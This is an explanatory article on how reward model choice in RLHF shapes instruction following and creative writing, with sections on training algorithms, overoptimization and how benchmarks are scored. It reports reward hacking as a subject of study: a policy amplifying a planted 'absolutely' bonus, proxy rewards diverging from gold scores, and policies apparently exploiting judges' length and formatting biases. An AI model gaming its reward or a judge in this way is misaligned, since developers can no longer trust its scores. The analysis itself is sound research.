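# How the choice of reward model affects instruction following and creative writing in RLHF-trained language models

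## What does a reward model do during RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or telling a good story. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage in the series of steps that developers call post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a raw text predictor on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then collect comparisons, in which a person (or, increasingly, another model) marks the better of two responses to a prompt, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the chat model, which reinforcement learning calls the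 policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores.

Some reward models output a single number, some are language models that write out a verdict, and some grade a response against a checklist. A developer can swap one for another without changing the policy, the prompts or the algorithm. The choice matters because, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the reward model's judgement is the only training signal that distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

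### One training step

For example, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. Each step used 64 prompts from a pool of about 7,500 real user requests, and the policy generated eight responses to each. The reward model scored each response, given its prompt, with a single number. The algorithm then adjusted the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens (word pieces) in higher-scoring responses more likely and those in lower-scoring ones less likely. The next step used new prompts and new responses from the updated policy. Training ended after 120 steps.

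The reward model gives the whole response a single score, so an essay's score doesn't show which paragraphs raised or lowered it. The policy is trained only on its own attempts and their scores, without reference answers, so training mostly amplifies things the policy already does some of the time.

### The objective

Written out, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

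Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy's response to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and responses. π₀, called the reference model, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀ and is zero when the two are identical. β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

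Training code usually estimates the divergence from the sampled responses, as the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), so the penalty is largest when the policy keeps producing text that the starting model would almost never have written. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase reward. Bhaskar and colleagues set β to 0.001, while *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 0.04 for a mathematics model. According to Lambert, many developers now omit the penalty when they train reasoning models on answers that a program can check, though most RLHF still includes it.

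### How PPO, GRPO and online DPO use the score

A raw score of 7 means little without a baseline for that prompt to compare it with. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they set this baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early RLHF systems, trains an extra network called the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. At each token, the value model predicts how much reward the response will end up with. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. To limit the size of each change, PPO drops a token from the update once its probability has shifted by more than a set ratio in the desired direction.

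Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, drops the value model and compares each response with its siblings. For a group of G responses to the same prompt, with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same value. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages come out at −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 10, 20, 20 and 30 would give exactly the same advantages, so a reward model's choice of scale drops out.

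This formula causes problems when a reward model gives responses equal or nearly equal scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no learning signal from that prompt, "however many of those rollouts were wrong". A coarse scorer that gives most responses the same mark therefore wastes much of the sampling. When scores are nearly equal, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference that may be noise pushes the policy as hard as a real one. Some researchers omit the division because it gives extra weight to these groups, and Bhaskar and colleagues' short outline of GRPO includes only the subtraction.

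Online DPO needs no scores at all. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in its original form trains on a fixed collection of response pairs. In the online version, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, the current policy writes two responses and an annotator model picks the better one. Calling the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻, training then minimizes

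−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimizing this raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the starting model. The formula has no place for how much better the winner was. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but spaces its scores badly can mislead GRPO and still serve online DPO perfectly well, and so can a judge that only ever answers "the first one".

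### The policy learns the scorer's mistakes too

In all of these algorithms, the reward model is the only measure of response quality. If it overrates a feature of a response, the update makes that feature more likely, just as it would for a feature that improved the response.

Bhaskar and colleagues showed this with a planted error. They added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely", then trained as usual. The word appeared in 3% of the policy's responses both at the start and after 40 steps, but in 19% after 70 steps and 95% after 100. A second policy, which wrote out its reasoning before each response, reached 96% by step 70. Because the first policy changed so late, inspecting it at step 40 would not have revealed the problem.

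### Overoptimization

The errors of an ordinary reward model are unknown, so measuring their effect would require people to re-grade the policy's responses repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

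The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off, and then fell. This pattern is overoptimization: past some point, further training against the reward model makes the responses worse by the standard that the reward model was supposed to stand in for. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

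for reinforcement learning, and d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is the early rate of improvement and b is how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and everything after that is loss.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The gold scores of a larger and a smaller policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize more.

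Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were simply the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, hard optimization would improve the gold score by less than the proxy predicted, but the gold score would still keep rising. A fall therefore implies more harmful errors. For example, the proxy may systematically overrate certain types of response, which optimization then favors. The KL penalty also helped less than its place in the objective suggests. In these runs it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given KL distance from its starting point, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

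Later work has extended the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to DPO-type methods, which train no separate reward model, using win rates according to GPT-4 as the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Going much beyond log M buys nothing and risks a decline. The logarithm is bad news for anyone hoping to fix the problem with data. On this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful KL budget and raises the gain by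 only about 40%. (Their tests used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's responses, so they bear on PPO and GRPO less directly.)

The gold evaluator in all of these experiments is a model. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the evaluator it was trained to imitate, but not how well that evaluator matches human preferences.

### Three scores that are easy to confuse

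Papers on reward models report several numbers that sound alike.

The training reward is the score that the reward model gives to the policy's responses during training. A scalar reward model (one that outputs a single number) learns from comparisons between responses, and adding the same constant to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, so an average of 12 from one reward model cannot be compared with an average of 3 from another. A rising training reward shows that the optimization is working, but the responses may not be improving, as the gold experiments showed.

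Static accuracy is how often a reward model agrees with labels marking which response in a pair is better. Measuring it involves no policy training. RewardBench was the first widely shared test set of this kind. Its responses are fixed, whereas the responses in training come from a policy that changes at every step to raise the reward model's score. After a few hundred steps, they may not resemble anything in the test set.

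The benchmark score measures how well the finished policy responds to a new set of prompts, as graded by a program or a different language model. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, trained against a reward model called Skywork but used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges on their chat and creative-writing benchmarks. Such a judge is also a proxy. If it shares a weakness with the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers, the policy's benchmark score will rise for the same wrong reason as its training reward.

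### Instruction following and creative writing

A reward model's errors do not matter equally everywhere, and two kinds of task lie near opposite ends of the range.

In benchmarks, instruction following means meeting explicit requirements. IFEval prompts include conditions such as "do not use commas", and the harder IFBench has conditions such as including three numbers in the 22nd sentence. A short program can check either condition. The benchmarks tend to use instructions that can be checked this way, but no program can settle whether an email is tactful.

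Creative writing has no reference answer. The benchmark Creative Writing V3 asks for story chapters under various constraints, and a language model grades each one, with final scores between 0 and 100. Two excellent chapters may have nothing in common, and competent readers may disagree about which is better. Training a policy for creative writing therefore has to rely on the judgment of a person or a model.

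In one run, Bhaskar and colleagues used GRPO to train a Llama model against the Skywork reward model, which had learned from general preference comparisons. The creative-writing score rose from 75.2 to 84.2, but on the instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval fell from 50.5 to 36.8 and IFBench barely changed, from 15.6 to 17.7. The researchers blame the reward model, because preference models have trouble detecting whether a response obeyed a rule such as a ban on commas. That would explain a flat score, but a drop of nearly 14 points suggests that the qualities the reward model rewarded also made the policy less likely to follow the rules.

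## How are chat, instruction-following and creative-writing benchmarks scored?

IFEval and IFBench use code to grade responses, while most chat and writing benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that writes its assessment as text. A pointwise judge scores each response on its own, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two and so requires a baseline model to supply the second response. The table gives the usual settings, though researchers often substitute a different judge.

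| Benchmark | Prompts | Grader | Standard of comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | Code | Explicit requirements | 0 to 100 |
| IFBench | 294 | Code | Explicit requirements | 0 to 100 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 0 to 100 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini's responses | 0 to 100 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | 0 to 100 |
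| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Responses from three models | −100 to 100 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 32, three stories each | A Claude model | Written criteria and other models' stories | 0 to 100, or an Elo rating |
| WritingBench | Over 1,000 | An LLM judge | Criteria written for each prompt | 1 to 10 |

### IFEval and IFBench: requirements checked by code

Each IFEval prompt includes one or more requirements that a few lines of code can check, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. The code marks each requirement as passed or failed. The same response always gets the same result, which is not true of benchmarks that use an LLM judge.

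IFEval reports accuracy in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of responses that meet every requirement in their prompt, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of all requirements met. If one response meets two of its three requirements and another meets its only one, prompt-level accuracy is 50% and instruction-level accuracy is 75%. Each measure has a strict and a loose version, so "the IFEval score" can be any of four numbers. The loose version repeats the check after removing things like a polite opening line or markdown asterisks, and counts a requirement as met if any variant of the response passes.

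IFBench works the same way but uses less familiar requirements, which makes it harder for a policy to do well by having practised the common ones. It has only 294 prompts, so each is worth about a third of a point. The rise from 15.6 to 17.7 in Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama run therefore amounts to about six more prompts.

### AlpacaEval 2 and length control

AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 mostly simple instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The policy responds to each instruction. The judge then receives this response and a stored baseline response in random order, and outputs the probability that the policy's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a policy that matches the baseline scores 50%.

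This raw win rate depends heavily on response length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the policy's responses had been as long as the baseline's. First they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

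P(policy wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γₓ )

ΔL is the length of the policy's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so a response that is already much longer gains little from extra length. γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. For each policy, θ is its general strength, φ is how much the length of its responses affects the judge's preference, and ψ is how its results vary with difficulty. Dubois and colleagues then remove the length term, recompute the probability for every instruction and average the results.

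Suppose, for illustration, that θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the difficulty term is zero and the policy's responses run one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the predicted win rate is σ(0.21), or about 55%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.4), or about 40%, so on this estimate the policy's apparent advantage comes from its longer responses.

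The correction uses difficulty values fixed by an earlier fit over many models, so adding a new policy to the leaderboard does not change old scores. The fit also slightly penalizes large values of φ. Without this penalty, a developer could truncate the responses that the policy handles badly, and the regression would attribute those losses to length and cancel them out.

With length control, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. Length control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses, perhaps unintentionally.

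The correction does not fully remove the effect of length. In the same test, an older GPT-4 model still ranged from 21.6% when concise to 33.8% when verbose. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama policy trained to obey length instructions, whose length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% as the target length changed. When two policies differ in verbosity, a gap of a few points between their scores may therefore still be due to length.

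The length correction can also remove real differences in quality, because the regression cannot separate useful length from padding. If a longer response wins because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, removing the length term also removes part of that advantage.

### Arena-Hard v2.0

Arena-Hard is meant to test models on prompts that strong models find difficult. For the first version, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo rate 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, then sampled 500 from the topics that rated well. Version 2.0 has 500 newer hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. According to Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, 253 of the hard prompts are about coding and the other 247 are about mathematics, a narrower range than "chat" suggests.

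For each hard prompt, the judge first writes its own answer. It then compares the two responses with that answer, looks for errors, and considers whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise. It gives one of five verdicts: a tie, or a slight or significant win for either response. The judge then repeats the procedure with the responses in the opposite order. If it always favors the first response, the policy gets a win in one order and a loss in the other, and these cancel. With two verdicts per prompt, the hard set produces 1,000 verdicts per policy.

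A "significantly better" verdict is worth three points to the winner and a "slightly better" verdict one, while a tie gives each side half a point. Suppose a policy receives six verdicts:

| Verdict | Points to the policy | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Strong win | 3 | 3 |
| Slight win | 1 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slight loss | 0 | 1 |
| Slight win | 1 | 1 |
| Strong loss | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 10 |

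The score is 55%, but other reasonable weights would change it. Counting every win equally would give 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. Spacing the five verdicts evenly between 0 and 100, as Yorke's main analysis does, would give 54%.

The hard prompts use o3-mini as the baseline, and the creative-writing prompts use Gemini 2.0 Flash. A policy that scores 15% on the hard prompts and 40% on creative writing may be no better at stories than at code, because each score is relative to a different model. Scores from two policies on the same set of prompts can be compared.

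A strong baseline also compresses the differences between weak policies' scores. An improvement of 0.2 in log-odds, the scale used in the next step, raises a policy from 50% to 55%, but raises one at 5% only to 6%. Small policies often score in the teens or lower against o3-mini, so even a substantial improvement can look minor.

The judge also varies. According to Yorke, the official setup for version 2.0 uses a Gemini 2.5 judge with style control, but developers can use GPT-4.1 instead, as Bhaskar and colleagues did. For AlpacaEval 2, they replaced the usual GPT-4 Turbo judge with GPT-4o. These choices don't affect comparisons between their own policies, but comparing their results with a public leaderboard would mix scores from different judges.

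### Style control

Arena-Hard turns verdicts into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strengths from wins and losses. It gives each model m a strength βₘ and assumes that

P(m beats the baseline b) = σ( βₘ − β_b )

When every model is compared only with the baseline, this fit returns the weighted win rate. The 55% win rate in our example corresponds to a strength difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

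The Bradley-Terry form matters because it leaves room for other explanations of a win. For style control, Li and colleagues added terms for how the two responses differ in appearance:

P(m beats b) = σ( βₘ − β_b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four z values are the differences between the two responses in token length and in the density of markdown headers, bold text and lists. Each γ estimates how much that feature sways the judge. The reported score uses only the β terms, as if both responses had the same length and formatting. If the style terms added 0.30 to the log-odds throughout our example, the policy's strength difference would drop from 0.20 to −0.10 and its score from 55% to about 47.5%.

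Each difference is relative, calculated as (A − B)/(A + B) and then rescaled. Before rescaling, a response of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula uses absolute lengths, so it would treat the two cases alike. Also unlike in AlpacaEval, all the models in the fit share the same γ values, so a policy's style-controlled score depends slightly on which other models are included.

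Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B different system prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Score | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

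Without style control, asking the model for detail raised its score by nine points, more than many published gains from a new reward model. With style control, the unmodified model scored highest. Asking for detail also raised the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash without style control and lowered them with it.

Style control can overcorrect, as the markdown row shows. Extra markdown raised the model's score by only 0.4 points before style control, but afterward the model scored 6.8 points below the unmodified version. This is probably because the shared γ adjusts every model's score for formatting at the average rate, whether or not formatting raised that model's score. Style control can also undercorrect. Gemini 1.5 Flash without markdown scored 62.5 after style control, against 75.5 for the ordinary version, so either banning markdown made its responses worse or the four features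 miss some of the style effects on the judge's ratings.

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or markdown, because a handful of system prompts failed to do so. Training against a reward model is a far more thorough search than trying a few prompts, and it can find features other than the four that the scores control for.

### WildBench

The 1,024 tasks in *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) come from real conversations with a chatbot and are longer and messier than AlpacaEval's. One asks for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with empirical data and references to ancient Indian history. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions to make verdicts less arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the questions, and people reviewed them. For the G20 essay, the questions include whether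 it exceeds 1,200 words and whether it has the historical references.

The WildBench judge reads the conversation, the checklist and the two responses, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, and then gives a single overall verdict. The checklist only guides that verdict, whereas rubric rewards grade each criterion separately and combine the results. Using checklists slightly raised the correlation between a pointwise version of the benchmark and human rankings, from 0.905 to 0.925.

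WildBench's main metric, WB-Reward, gives a response 100 points for "much better", 50 for "slightly better", 0 for a tie, and −50 or −100 for the corresponding losses, according to the benchmark's code page (allenai's *WildBench*). The final score is the average over all tasks. Because the scale is 200 points wide, a 10-point gain is comparable to a 5-point gain on a scale from 0 to 100.

WildBench controls for length with a rule instead of a regression. A slight win becomes a tie if the winner's response is more than K characters longer than the loser's. Lin and colleagues found that K = 500 agreed best with human rankings. A "much better" verdict stands regardless of length, so longer responses can still raise a policy's score if they lead the judge to give that verdict.

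The official score averages results against three baselines of different strength. Llama 3 70B scored −19 against GPT-4 Turbo, 31.9 against Claude 3 Haiku and 50.2 against Llama 2 70B, for an average of 21. The choice of baseline can also change the apparent size of an improvement. Bhaskar and colleagues used one GPT-4 baseline, then tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as a stronger one. With the change, a Llama policy trained with GRPO fell from 33.2 to −34.4. Its counterpart that reasoned before responding fell from 38.1 to −27.1, so the gap between the two widened from 4.9 to 7.3 points.

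For WildBench's second metric, WB-Score, the judge rates each response on its own from 1 to 10, and the benchmark subtracts 5 and doubles the result. WB-Score and WB-Reward can rank models differently. Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus on WB-Reward (21 to 20.1) but lower on WB-Score (60.4 to 63.1).

### Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench

Creative Writing v3 is part of the EQ-Bench family of benchmarks. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes a test in which a model writes three pieces for each of 32 prompts, or 96 in all, covering areas such as humor, romance and unusual perspectives. A judge marks each piece against written criteria, and the benchmark averages the marks into a rubric score between 0 and 100. In a separate stage, the judge compares pieces from different models in pairs, and the benchmark converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating, as in chess.

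A rubric score grades each story on its own, so even a high score doesn't show whether another model's story was better. An Elo rating does compare models, but it depends on the pool of opponents, so developers who want a rating comparable to the public leaderboard have to include the benchmark's stored results from earlier models. People do confuse the two measures. For example, LLM Stats ranks Grok-4.1 Thinking, with 1721.9, in the same list as a Qwen model with 87.5%, although the first number is evidently an Elo rating and the second a rubric score.

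Bhaskar and colleagues report only the rubric score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, whereas the benchmark's example command uses Claude Sonnet 4. The Llama policy's score of 84.2 is therefore GPT-4.1's rating of its stories, not a win rate against other models.

WritingBench covers business, academic and legal writing as well as fiction. A language model writes five criteria for each prompt, and a judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each. This suits practical writing, where the prompt often implies what a good response must contain, but for a poem the criteria reflect the language model's opinion of what makes the poem good.

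### How repeatable are the verdicts?

All judge-based scores depend on the judge giving roughly the same verdict each time it compares the same responses. Yorke tested this on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 by keeping the responses fixed and varying only the judging. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini's responses against those of the baseline, o3-mini. The judge's version was fixed and its temperature was set to zero, which is supposed to minimize randomness.

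Yorke tested eight sets of judge instructions, one for each combination of three choices. The instructions varied in whether the judge used Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether it reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict label, and whether they included a note describing the prompt as a coding task. Yorke ran each setup twice and the default a third time.

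The three default runs gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, all within about a point of each other. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Most of these moved into or out of a tie, and only 2% flipped from a win to a loss or the reverse. The total stayed steady because the changes largely canceled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Close calls changed most often. On a rerun, 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins.

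Changing the instructions had less predictable effects:

| Change from the default setup | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Coding note added | +0.47 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy-first criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% |
| Verdict label only | −4.09 | 41.6% |

The label-only judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%, which pulled the score towards 50. It was also more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but consistency alone doesn't make it the better judge, since a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent. The result also doesn't isolate the value of reasoning, because the label-only instructions dropped the steps of writing an answer and correcting errors as well.

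Switching judges can also change many individual verdicts while barely changing the total score. In an earlier set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points.

Most prompts have no correct answer to check a judge's verdict against, but one programming task came with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. The default judge recorded a decisive win for the failing program in May 2026 but reversed that verdict in August.

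Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many prompts were close calls. A more lopsided pair would probably show fewer changes, but two policies trained from the same starting model with different reward models are often closely matched too. Small changes in score can also alter a model's rank when many models have similar scores. When Yorke applied Arena-Hard's own scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three identical runs.

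### How large a difference can a benchmark show?

Judge noise alone could explain scores of 50% and 52% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts for two policies that differ only in the reward model used to train them. Yorke's three default scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.6, or 0.85. Rerunning the judge on the same responses would therefore move the score by 1.7 points or more about one time in twenty. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three runs.

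The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty, because another 500 hard prompts would give somewhat different scores even if the judge were perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues estimated the total uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the scores many times from random resamples of the verdicts. For models near the middle of the scale, the 95% intervals were about ±2.5 points. The interval for the difference between two such scores is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about ±3.5 points.

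With one run each, a gap of less than about two points between two reward models is almost no evidence of which policy is better on prompts of this kind, while a gap of about four points is good evidence. Researchers who have both sets of verdicts, not just the two percentages, can detect smaller differences by comparing the policies prompt by prompt, because both answer the same prompts and some of the variation cancels.

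The creative-writing set has half as many prompts as the hard set, so its margin of error is √2 times as large, or around five points for a difference between two scores. Near 15%, where small policies often score, the intervals on the hard prompts shrink to about ±1.5 points, and a difference of just over two points can be detected. But scores are compressed near the bottom of the scale, so two points there represent about as large a difference in strength as three or four in the middle. Detecting a one-point difference near 50% would take about 6,000 prompts, roughly twelve times as many as the hard set has.

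The same reasoning applies to benchmarks scored by code, although they have no judge noise. On IFEval, a policy that passes half of the 541 prompts has a 95% interval of ±4.2 points, and two such policies must differ by about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. On IFBench, which has 294 prompts, the required difference is about 6.5 points when pass rates are near 20%. The Llama policy's drop of nearly 14 points on IFEval is well above the threshold, while its rise of 2.1 points on IFBench is well below it. Creative Writing v3 is harder to assess because its 96 pieces come from only 32 prompts. Writing three stories per prompt averages out lucky attempts but doesn't show how the policy would handle a different prompt.

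High correlations with human rankings do not lower these thresholds. Lin and colleagues' correlation of 0.98 for WB-Reward comes from six models, and Dubois and colleagues' 0.98 comes from 38 models that range from weak to excellent. A benchmark can rank such a set of models almost correctly and still be unable to separate two policies three points apart.

All of these figures hold the two policies fixed, but chance in training also affects a comparison of reward models. Training samples different responses each time, so a second run with the same reward model and a different random seed produces a different policy with a different score. Researchers have to train several policies with each reward model to measure this variation, because rejudging the first policy's responses doesn't capture it.

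## How does each kind of reward model turn a response into a reward?

GRPO needs a score for every response in a group, and online DPO needs a winner from each pair. Some reward models produce these in a single pass over the response, while others first write an analysis or work through a list of questions. The design affects which differences between responses influence the policy's training and how much compute the judging takes.

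### Scalar reward models

To build a scalar reward model, developers take an ordinary language model and add one small layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. They train it on annotators' comparisons, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption as Arena-Hard's scoring: the further one response's score is above the other's, the more likely it is to be the preferred one. As Lambert derives it, the loss for one pair is

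−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. If the model scores both equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2, so pairs in the wrong order drive most of the learning.

This loss uses only which response the annotator preferred, although annotators often also record the strength of the preference, m. One variant subtracts m from the score gap inside σ, so the preferred response needs a larger lead when the preference is strong. Meta used this margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Another variant multiplies the loss by m, which works much like repeating the pair m times in the training data.

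The main alternative is regression. Annotators rate each response on its own, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and training minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and their rating.

For years, developers had no fair comparison of the two methods, because each needs a different kind of data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. Three to five people compared each pair, with no option to call a tie. After removing pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference, the researchers had 7,118 left. They used this data to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured their static accuracy on RewardBench:

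| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The methods performed nearly equally well once the Bradley-Terry loss made good use of preference strength. Combining them helped a little, probably because ratings and comparisons contain different information. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs they had rated equally helpful.

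The two methods produce different scales. Regression scores mostly stay within the range of the ratings, so a 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt. The scores of Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and each can only be compared with scores for other responses to the same prompt. GRPO removes the overall scale, but an extreme score can still shrink the differences between the others. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −30 give advantages of 0.65, 0.58, 0.50 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the worst response but hardly distinguishes between the other three.

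A scalar reward model can learn any pattern in the annotators' choices, including qualities of tone that nobody could define. It also learns their biases, and its score doesn't show which of these patterns influenced it. To enforce a word limit, developers would have to train the model on new comparisons in which the limit decides the winner, instead of just writing an instruction. Even then, the model would have to estimate the length in a single pass, without counting.

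### Pointwise LLM judges

A pointwise judge reads grading instructions, a prompt and one response, and outputs a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a scale from 0 to 9. Whole-number scores would leave many responses in a group tied, so the researchers used the judge's probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it outputs one. They took the probabilities of the ten possible scores, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the expected score:

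s = Σ k · p(k)

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the reward is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. A response with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same scores gets 6.9. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the different rewards let GRPO favor the first. Developers can also sample the judge's score many times and average the results, but this takes more compute.

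A capable chat model can act as a judge without further training. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, using about 164,000 examples. Their gold evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had scored the responses in those examples under rules that emphasized precise instruction following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

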